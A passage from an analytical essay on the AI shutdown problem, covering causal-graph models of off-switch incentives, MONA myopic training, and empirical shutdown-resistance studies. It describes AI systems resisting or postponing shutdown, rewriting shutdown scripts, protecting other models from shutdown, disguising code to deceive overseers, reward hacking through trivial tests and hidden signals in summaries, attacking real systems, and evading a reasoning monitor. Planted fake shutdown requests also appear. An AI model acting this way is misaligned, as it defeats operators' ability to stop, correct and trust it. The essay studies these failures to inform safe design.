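So far, every path to the button has started at the agent's action. But an overseer might read the agent's code or run it in a simulator and decide, before the agent does anything, whether to press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 for working fast, 8 for working slowly, and 0 if it is stopped. The overseer forecasts the agent's policy and presses the button with probability 0.9 if the policy is to work fast and 0.1 if it is to work slowly.

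An agent that chooses a single act treats the forecast as already made. Whatever the chance *p* of a press, going fast scores 10(1 − *p*) and going slowly scores 8(1 − *p*), so it goes fast. The overseer has foreseen this, so *p* is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. An agent that chooses a policy, and knows that the forecast depends on it, compares 1 for going fast with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for going slowly, where *p* is 0.1, so it goes slowly to avoid a press.

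MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, diagram both ways of choosing. Their diagram includes mechanism variables like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, so the agent's policy has its own node. In the overseer case, one path runs from the agent's policy to its act, and another runs from the policy to the overseer's forecasting mechanism, then to the forecast and the button. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from policy to act, so the choice of act does not affect the forecast, while intervening on the policy leaves both paths open.

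MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to analyse Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time puts a million dollars in a closed box if it forecasts that the player will take only that box. A second, open box always holds a thousand dollars. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both boxes, while an agent that intervenes on its policy takes only the closed one.

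They also consider a version in which the player can see what is in both boxes. The equivalent for a shutdown button is an overseer who announces the forecast before the agent acts. Applying their analysis gives these results:

| How the agent evaluates its options | Forecast kept secret | Forecast announced |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on the act | fast | fast |
| Treats the act as evidence about the forecast | slow | fast |
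| Intervenes on the policy and ignores what it has since observed | slow | slow |

Announcing the forecast removes the incentive only for the agent that treats its act as evidence. It also allows an agent to make every forecast wrong by adopting the rule of doing the opposite of whatever the overseer announces. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making forecasts depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. For example, the overseer might forecast what the agent would do if told that it will go slowly.

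A path-specific objective that cuts only the arrow from act to button doesn't block the path through the forecast, so an agent that chooses a policy still goes slowly to avoid a press. An intervention on the button blocks that path too, because it also removes the arrow from the forecast to the button. If the button is not pressed, going fast then scores 10 and going slowly scores 8, and if the button is pressed, the agent stops either way. The agent therefore goes fast, whether it chooses an act or a policy.

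That may not be an improvement, since the overseer presumably wanted the agent to go slowly. But suppose the agent can also go fast and disguise its code so that the overseer forecasts "slow". If the disguise takes 0.5 off the score for going fast, this option scores 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 when the forecast counts, more than the 7.2 for honestly going slowly. With an intervention on the button, the disguise scores 9.5 and going fast openly scores 10, so the agent has no motive to deceive the overseer, but the overseer can also no longer deter it from going fast.

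The path reopens if the forecast can stop the agent in some way other than the button. Suppose an overseer who forecasts "fast" also cuts the mains power half the time, and never does so after forecasting "slow". Under do(button = not pressed), going fast openly scores 5, going slowly scores 8 and going fast in disguise scores 9.5, so the agent again has a reason to deceive the overseer. Taylor's example of humans who turn to bombs when the button jams also involves a way of stopping the agent that the intervention on the button doesn't block. Here, though, the path starts at the policy, so a graph that begins with the agent's action doesn't show it.

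Wentworth accepted that the two-subagent design probably fails in the usual ways on problems like Newcomb's, and suggested intervening on every simulated instance of the button as well as the real one. This would cover an overseer who predicts the agent's behavior by running it in a simulator with its own button, but it wouldn't cover shutdown by cutting the mains power.

### Copies of the agent

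An overseer could also watch one copy of an agent to decide whether to stop another. MacDermott and colleagues show that whether the second copy's policy influences the first copy's behaviour depends on what it means to intervene on a policy. If it means altering the program on one machine, the other copy behaves as before, and the graph has no arrow between them. If it means changing what the shared code does wherever it runs, both copies change. They call this second kind of graph logical-causal.

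With the figures from the previous example, an agent that uses the physical graph goes fast. An agent that uses the logical graph reasons that if it goes fast, the copy under observation will too, so it again compares 1 with 7.2 and goes slowly.

The designers could not discover this incentive by experimenting on the two machines. If they altered one program, they would see no change in the other and correctly conclude that there is no physical arrow between them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover the effects of logical interventions by observation and experiment. They also warn that where safety proposals rely on several agents policing one another, agents that reason this way could instead cooperate against their overseers.

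### Games in which the players have different graphs

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents the decisions and utilities of several agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes a graphical test on such diagrams for whether an agent's best decision rule depends on how a given variable works. Applied to a shutdown button, the test checks whether the agent would change its policy if the operators responded differently. But a standard MAID assumes that all the agents know the diagram is correct.

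*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its model has a list of possible situations, one of which is the real one. Each situation contains a diagram and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole list. Each situation therefore specifies how things are, what each agent believes, what each believes about the others' beliefs, and so on.

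In one example, a human tests whether an AI reports its capabilities honestly. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1, and both can see whether it does. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying it. The AI wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to keep highly capable systems out of use. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects to get 1. The human rejects it whenever the report is false, so it gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, but it would have got 1 by reporting honestly.

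This outcome is not an equilibrium of either the human's diagram or the AI's, so an analyst who studied only one of them wouldn't predict it. Game theorists usually handle differences in belief by supposing that everyone started with the same probabilities and then received different information. That is impossible here because the AI gives the real situation a probability of zero in every situation on the list, so any shared starting probabilities would also have to give it zero.

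Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games have Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but find these equilibria unconvincing as predictions. An equilibrium can require the AI to expect the human to act randomly in the game the AI thinks they are playing. They instead start from the deepest level of belief and work upwards. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects an honest report. This imagined human would deploy the AI after a report of low capabilities, so the AI always reports low capabilities. The real human understands this reasoning and deploys the AI only if the report is true.

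The method also applies to the disabled relay, with the agent's graph as the real one. Suppose the operators lose 1 each time they inspect and repair the relay before a run, and lose 100 if a shutdown fails. The agent can't reach the relay on their graph, so they see no point in inspecting it. The agent knows this and disables the relay, because disabling it scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 7. If the operators want to stop the agent in 30 per cent of runs, skipping the inspection saves them 1 per run but loses them 30 on average. If the agent mistakenly thought they inspected the relay before every run, it would leave the relay alone, because it would expect disabling it to score only 6.

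Someone still has to write the list of situations. Foxabbott and colleagues note that the "real" diagram can also be read as the outside modeller's beliefs. Designers who have never thought of the maintenance software can't include a situation in which the agent uses it.

### Wrong graphs and accurate data

An agent that learns from experience may seem unlikely to keep a wrong graph for long. Economists have studied how it can. Most economic models assume that everyone shares the modeller's view of how the economy works, which the economist Thomas Sargent called "communism of models". Spiegler (2021), in *A Simple Model of Monetary Policy under Phillips-Curve Causal Disagreements*, gives the true graph to a central bank and a different one to the public. The public fits its graph G to accurate data using

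p_G(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | its causes in G) × … × p(xₙ | its causes in G).

Every factor on the right is a true frequency, but if G is wrong, their product can still be the wrong joint distribution and so give wrong predictions about an action's effects.

In Spiegler's model, the bank wants to keep inflation close to a varying target but also to keep output steady. Expected inflation cancels part of the effect of actual inflation on output. If it cancels half, and the public forecasts accurately, the bank's best policy raises inflation by 0.8 points for every point that the target rises. If the public's graph makes its forecast insensitive to policy, the best increase falls to 0.5 points. The bank has the right graph but still has to account for the public's wrong one, and designers would likewise have to account for an agent's wrong graph.

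Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, use Spiegler's earlier example to explain how someone's behaviour can sustain a mistake. A person mistakes a symptom of a disease for its cause and can take a food supplement that hides the symptom. If the person never takes the supplement, the symptom and the disease occur together, so the supplement looks effective. If the person always takes it, that correlation disappears and the supplement looks useless. The person therefore ends up taking it some of the time.

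The same thing can happen with a shutdown button. Suppose a fault occurs in 20 per cent of runs, and the operators always notice it and press the button, which lowers the agent's utility by 10. The fault also triggers an alarm, which the operators ignore. Before each run, the agent can mute the alarm, which lowers its utility by 1.8. The agent's causal graph has no variable for the fault and runs from muting to alarm to button. The designers have cut the direct arrow from the agent's action to the button. They know that the operators ignore the alarm, so they see no need to cut an arrow from alarm to button.

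If the agent never mutes the alarm, a press follows every alarm and never occurs without one. The agent calculates that muting would reduce the chance of a press from 20 per cent to zero, which is worth 2, so it starts to mute the alarm. The true chance of a press stays at 20 per cent, so more presses happen without an alarm, and muting looks less useful. Once the agent mutes the alarm in four runs out of nine, a press occurs in 10 per cent of the runs without an alarm. According to the agent's graph, the chance of a press is then 10 per cent with muting and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 per cent without. The difference is worth exactly 1.8, so the agent has no reason to mute more or less often.

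Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, because the agent's behaviour produces data that justify the behaviour when the agent interprets them through its graph. A cruder graph with a single arrow from muting to button would have avoided the mistake, because the agent would have found that presses were equally common either way and left the alarm alone. Ambuehl and colleagues report Spiegler's proof that, in general, an agent that observes nothing before acting always makes correct predictions about its own action if its graph, or another that implies the same pattern of dependence, directly connects the action and all the outcomes it cares about, with no arrows into them from other variables.

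Errors of this kind can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a proof that fitting the chain X → Y → Z to normally distributed data can produce an apparent correlation of up to 0.5 between X and Z when the true correlation is zero. With enough intermediate variables, the apparent correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) studies the long-run behaviour of players who act optimally but learn with models that may exclude the truth. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Spiegler's framework is a special case of this theory. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) works in the opposite direction, using an agent's choices to identify and test the causal model behind them. Such a test might show where the muted alarm sits in the agent's graph.

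### Whether learning would undo an imposed model

Spiegler's agents never question their graphs. Ambuehl and colleagues note that the person taking the supplement could have discovered the mistake by comparing how often the disease occurred with and without the supplement. A capable agent might well make such checks, which would be a problem for any shutdown design that relies on the agent having a false belief.

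*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models, chooses the best action and updates the probabilities after seeing the result. The agent also has a rule for what to believe after an event it had considered impossible. It is in a steady state if the result of its best action doesn't change its beliefs.

The paper gives two examples of false models. In one, a tribe prays before every dawn because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. It never learns that it is wrong because it never skips a day. In the other, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects the bounty to produce an outcome worth −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing, but people start breeding cobras for the money and the outcome is −5. The governor's model can't explain this, so the governor abandons the model and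 withdraws the bounty.

Suppose designers train an agent to be certain that a button press won't stop it. The agent has no reason to prevent a press, and as long as nobody presses the button, it sees nothing to contradict its belief. When somebody does press it, the agent stops. If the operators then restart the agent with its logs intact, it finds evidence that it can't explain with its model and has to revise the model. Once it learns that a press can stop it, it may no longer be indifferent to the button.

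If the agent believes that its actions don't affect the chance of a press, evidence would change that belief more gradually. Suppose the agent expects a press in 30 per cent of runs whatever it does, but assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a rival model in which going fast leads to a press 90 per cent of the time. Each fast run that ends in a press triples the odds on the rival model. After seven such runs in a row, the odds are 2,187 times higher, and the agent considers the rival model more than twice as likely as its original belief.

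If the agent gave the rival model a probability of exactly zero, these runs wouldn't change its mind, because its original model allows for a press in any run. But an agent that rules out the truth can still behave unstably. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that considers only two models. Each predicts that a different action succeeds 75 per cent of the time and that the other succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In reality, both succeed half the time. Whichever action the agent prefers does worse than expected, which favours the model in which the other action is better, so the agent switches between them forever.

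False beliefs also differ in how easily data can refute them. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a learner that knows the exact joint distribution of every variable it has heard of. They prove that learning of new variables can refute the learner's model only if leaving them out had led it to reverse or invent an arrow. An agent might therefore never discover from such data that its model lacks a relay. If an agent tracks both its actions and the button but believes they are unconnected, that belief is easier to refute because the correlation between them is already visible. These results concern a learner that only observes, so an agent that experiments with its hardware could discover more.

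Designers may also want to correct an agent's false belief, such as the belief that alarms cause presses. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that this can be difficult because removing a believed causal link requires revealing every common cause, even though one or two well-chosen variables can convince a careful learner that a link exists. Suppose two kinds of fault both trigger the alarm and lead to a press. If the designers tell the agent about only one kind, alarms and presses will still occur together in the runs without that fault, and the agent will still see evidence of a link.

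These difficulties concern the agent's beliefs, but an agent can plan under an intervention without believing that it will happen, as a reply to Wentworth and Lorell pointed out. Records of fast runs that ended in a press don't count against do(button = not pressed), because the intervention replaces the equation that those records are evidence about. The agent can still learn about everything that happens after a press. Spiegler describes professional forecasters who similarly use a model they know is a simplification and aren't troubled when some of its predictions fail. Learning about the world therefore wouldn't by itself undo a planning model of the kind Holtman proposed.

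Curiosity could still lead such an agent to interfere with its shutdown equipment. Halpern and colleagues extend their model to an agent that suspects it has overlooked something. The agent estimates each action's chance of producing a surprise and how much the surprise would be worth. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 100, a surprise is worth 150, and tinkering with the relay is worth 60 if nothing unexpected happens. If the chance of a surprise is 30 per cent, tinkering is worth 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 87, and the agent keeps working. At 50 per cent, tinkering is worth 105, and the agent tinkers with the relay instead. It gains nothing here by avoiding a button press, so an intervention on the button doesn't remove its motive for tinkering.

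Further training is a more direct threat, because it can change the planner itself. Suppose the designers build an agent that plans under an intervention on the button, then continue to train it on the rewards it actually earns. In the overseer example, the planner recommends going fast openly, which earns 1 on average when real button presses are counted. Going slowly earns 7.2, and going fast in disguise earns 8.55. Training on those rewards favours any change that moves the agent towards the disguise, even though the disguise had no advantage under the original planner's calculations. To prevent this, the designers would have to apply the same intervention when they calculate the training rewards.

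## 2025 and 2026: path cutting and shutdown tests in trained models

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried cutting the causal path from an agent's present action to its later rewards in training. They used this method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to train language models and a simple grid-world agent. Farquhar also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives. None of the *MONA* experiments included a shutdown button, but a button can lie on such a path.

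### Training one step at a time

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent has to combine two or more steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own code can write easy tests first and bad code afterwards.

Let r_i be the reward at step i, and let T be the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

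r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T,

possibly with a discount on later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but training rewards only the preparations that look useful to the overseer.

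Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, and operators press its shutdown button after the first step half the time. The agent can block the button by giving up 0.5 at the first step. Under ordinary training, leaving the button alone is worth 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 and blocking it is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so training favours blocking. Under MONA, even if the overseer doesn't notice the blocking and gives both actions the same approval, leaving the button alone is still worth 0.5 more.

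But suppose the overseer approves of actions in proportion to the work they will lead to, and realises that blocking the button leads to more work. Approval is then 4.5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for blocking it, so the agent learns to block it. The overseer's forecast restores the path through the button. MONA therefore makes the overseer's causal model part of the objective, and designers have to rely on the overseer to disapprove of blocking.

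### The diagram behind MONA

Farquhar and colleagues draw one causal influence diagram for ordinary training and one for MONA. In both, the action a_i influences the state s_i, which influences the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Each state influences the reward at its own step. For the agent choosing a_i, every reward from step i onwards is a utility in the ordinary diagram, while only r_i and A_i are utilities in the MONA diagram.

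Under Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper, an agent trained with MONA has control incentives over s_i, r_i and A_i when it chooses a_i, but none over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all the states and rewards from step i onwards. The proof uses Everitt and colleagues' path criterion. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from a_i through the successive states to each later reward. In the MONA diagram, the action still affects the later states, but no path leads from them to a utility.

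The part of the theorem about later states follows directly from the criterion. The other part is worded too strongly, since a path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one.

A path-specific objective needs a variable for the button and a default value for it. MONA needs neither because it cuts at a point in time, so nobody has to find the button inside the agent's learned model. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can disable its button and benefit within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and warn that this could severely constrain very capable agents.

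The researchers drew the diagram themselves, from a training procedure they had also written. This is the most favourable case for a designer's graph, because the designers choose the training rewards. The diagram still rests on the assumption about the overseer that no arrow runs from later states to A_i. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action, as the researchers acknowledge.

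The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained model may have tendencies from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not guarantee the absence of multi-step reward hacking, even with perfect optimisation. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step brings a high immediate reward, and then be in a position to complete the hack. They also show that looking further ahead need not increase an agent's total reward. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

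### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. These results held across ten training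 runs per method.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always correct, while a rule based on income and expenses was correct 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

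The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance.

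The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Training with a longer horizon led the agent to do this, while MONA prevented it. When training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed the behavior, so the method can correct it as well as prevent it.

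### When the approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when their diagram lacks an arrow. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of having a second, fixed model make the decision from the agent's summary. This created a path from the summary through the second model's decision to the approval, and reward hacking returned. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone steered the second model towards the rewarded answer.

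The MONA paper describes several ways to produce approval. In the safest version, overseers approve of an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent then does. In the least restrictive version, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and rewards the action based on the outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary training.

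Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied approval from trained classifiers in the grid game. The first two rows below are results that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third is from the best new run with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
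| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. That run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might produce either a competent agent or a new form of cheating.

Even with good approval, MONA can keep an agent from learning good actions whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, which they think designers can still monitor and correct.

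### Language models told to shut down

The causal definitions also assume that an agent's picture of its off switch matches its designers'. Several groups have tested how language models respond to shutdown. Nobody had trained these models for causal indifference, so the tests do not measure whether it works, but they give some evidence about what the models take a shutdown request to be.

The best-known study is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. In Thorstad's account, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and were told partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

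Resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the instruction added that models should comply even if this interfered with their task, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

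Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models once their instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. It was also absent when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model.

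These results count against a strong drive for self-preservation in those models, but they do not show whether the models were indifferent to shutdown. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its problems is responding to the path from shutdown to its task, which the causal definitions try to cut. An instruction that puts shutdown first may leave that path in place and only give stopping a higher value. Raising the fixed reward *c* in Soares and colleagues' model has a similar effect, and can give an agent a reason to get itself shut down. None of these rates measures whether a model would try to get the shutdown button pressed.

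### Who sent the request?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is the broadest test so far, and it treats the source of a shutdown request as part of the problem. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and in SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Seven models were tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three datasets, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points, for 63,000 evaluations.

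A model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check whether the shutdown request carried a trusted operator's signature. With this check available, models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without any signature or check. In a third test, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

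| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

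The designers' variable is whether an authorised operator has asked the agent to stop. Without a signature, the model receives only text that looks like such a request and cannot verify its source. Gemini usually treated the text as genuine and so accepted some fake requests, while Qwen often did not and so rejected some real ones. In a causal graph, the operator's decision and the text the model receives are separate variables, and the signature check lets a model infer the decision from the text.

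Better information did not remove every failure, since 60.8 per cent of the SWE-chat responses that failed to comply came after the check had confirmed the request. In about a quarter of all SWE-chat failures, the model said that the task came first, which was the most common reason given. In another 18.5 per cent, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Some models also interpreted the request differently than intended. When Kimi was told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

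In all three collections, models complied most reliably when they were told in the request that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. This fits the explanation that they continue because the task is unfinished, since cancelling it removes the value of continuing. The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence, and Biyani and colleagues do not treat them as proof of what caused the behaviour.

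As its authors point out, the test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant. Carey and Everitt's weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", has the same gap. The benchmark tests also did not execute the models' commands, and a reply agreeing to stop does not show that a running system would stay off.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, their estimates averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat and at least 0.95 for each benchmark. Transcripts from ordinary use averaged 0.81, so by these judges' estimates the SWE-chat tests were about as realistic as real work.

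### Interference, other models and restarts

A model's record of compliance may be a poor guide to whether it would interfere with its off switch. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports on an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Without added guardrails, V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown mechanism in 40 per cent of the relevant tests. It failed far less often in Biyani and colleagues' main tests, which gave models no mechanism to tamper with. Concordia's researchers stressed that they saw the behaviour in scripted tests, not in live use.

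Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models may have picked up a human pattern of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, cutting the causal path through a model's own shutdown button would not remove its motive to protect other models, because their buttons are separate variables.

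One real-world case raises the question of what counts as shutdown. According to *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, an internal OpenAI model that was assisting a researcher read in a work chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but decided against it. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

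Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment, but that preparing for shutdown could make other failures more serious. The preparation in this case was open and probably useful. But shutting down one instance did not end the work, and a graph with a single variable for "the agent is running" would not have shown that the work continued. In an emergency, operators would need the button to stop the work as well as the instance.

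### Models told they were in a simulation

A model may also act on a picture of its surroundings that differs from the one in its instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models.

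In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

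Anthropic tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 at points in the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated therefore cannot fully explain what it did. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

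These experiments use interventions to find which beliefs a model's choices depend on, a harder version of inferring beliefs from behaviour. Designers could apply the same method to a shutdown button by changing what a model learns about the button and checking whether its actions change. Reading the model's own account would be less reliable. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.
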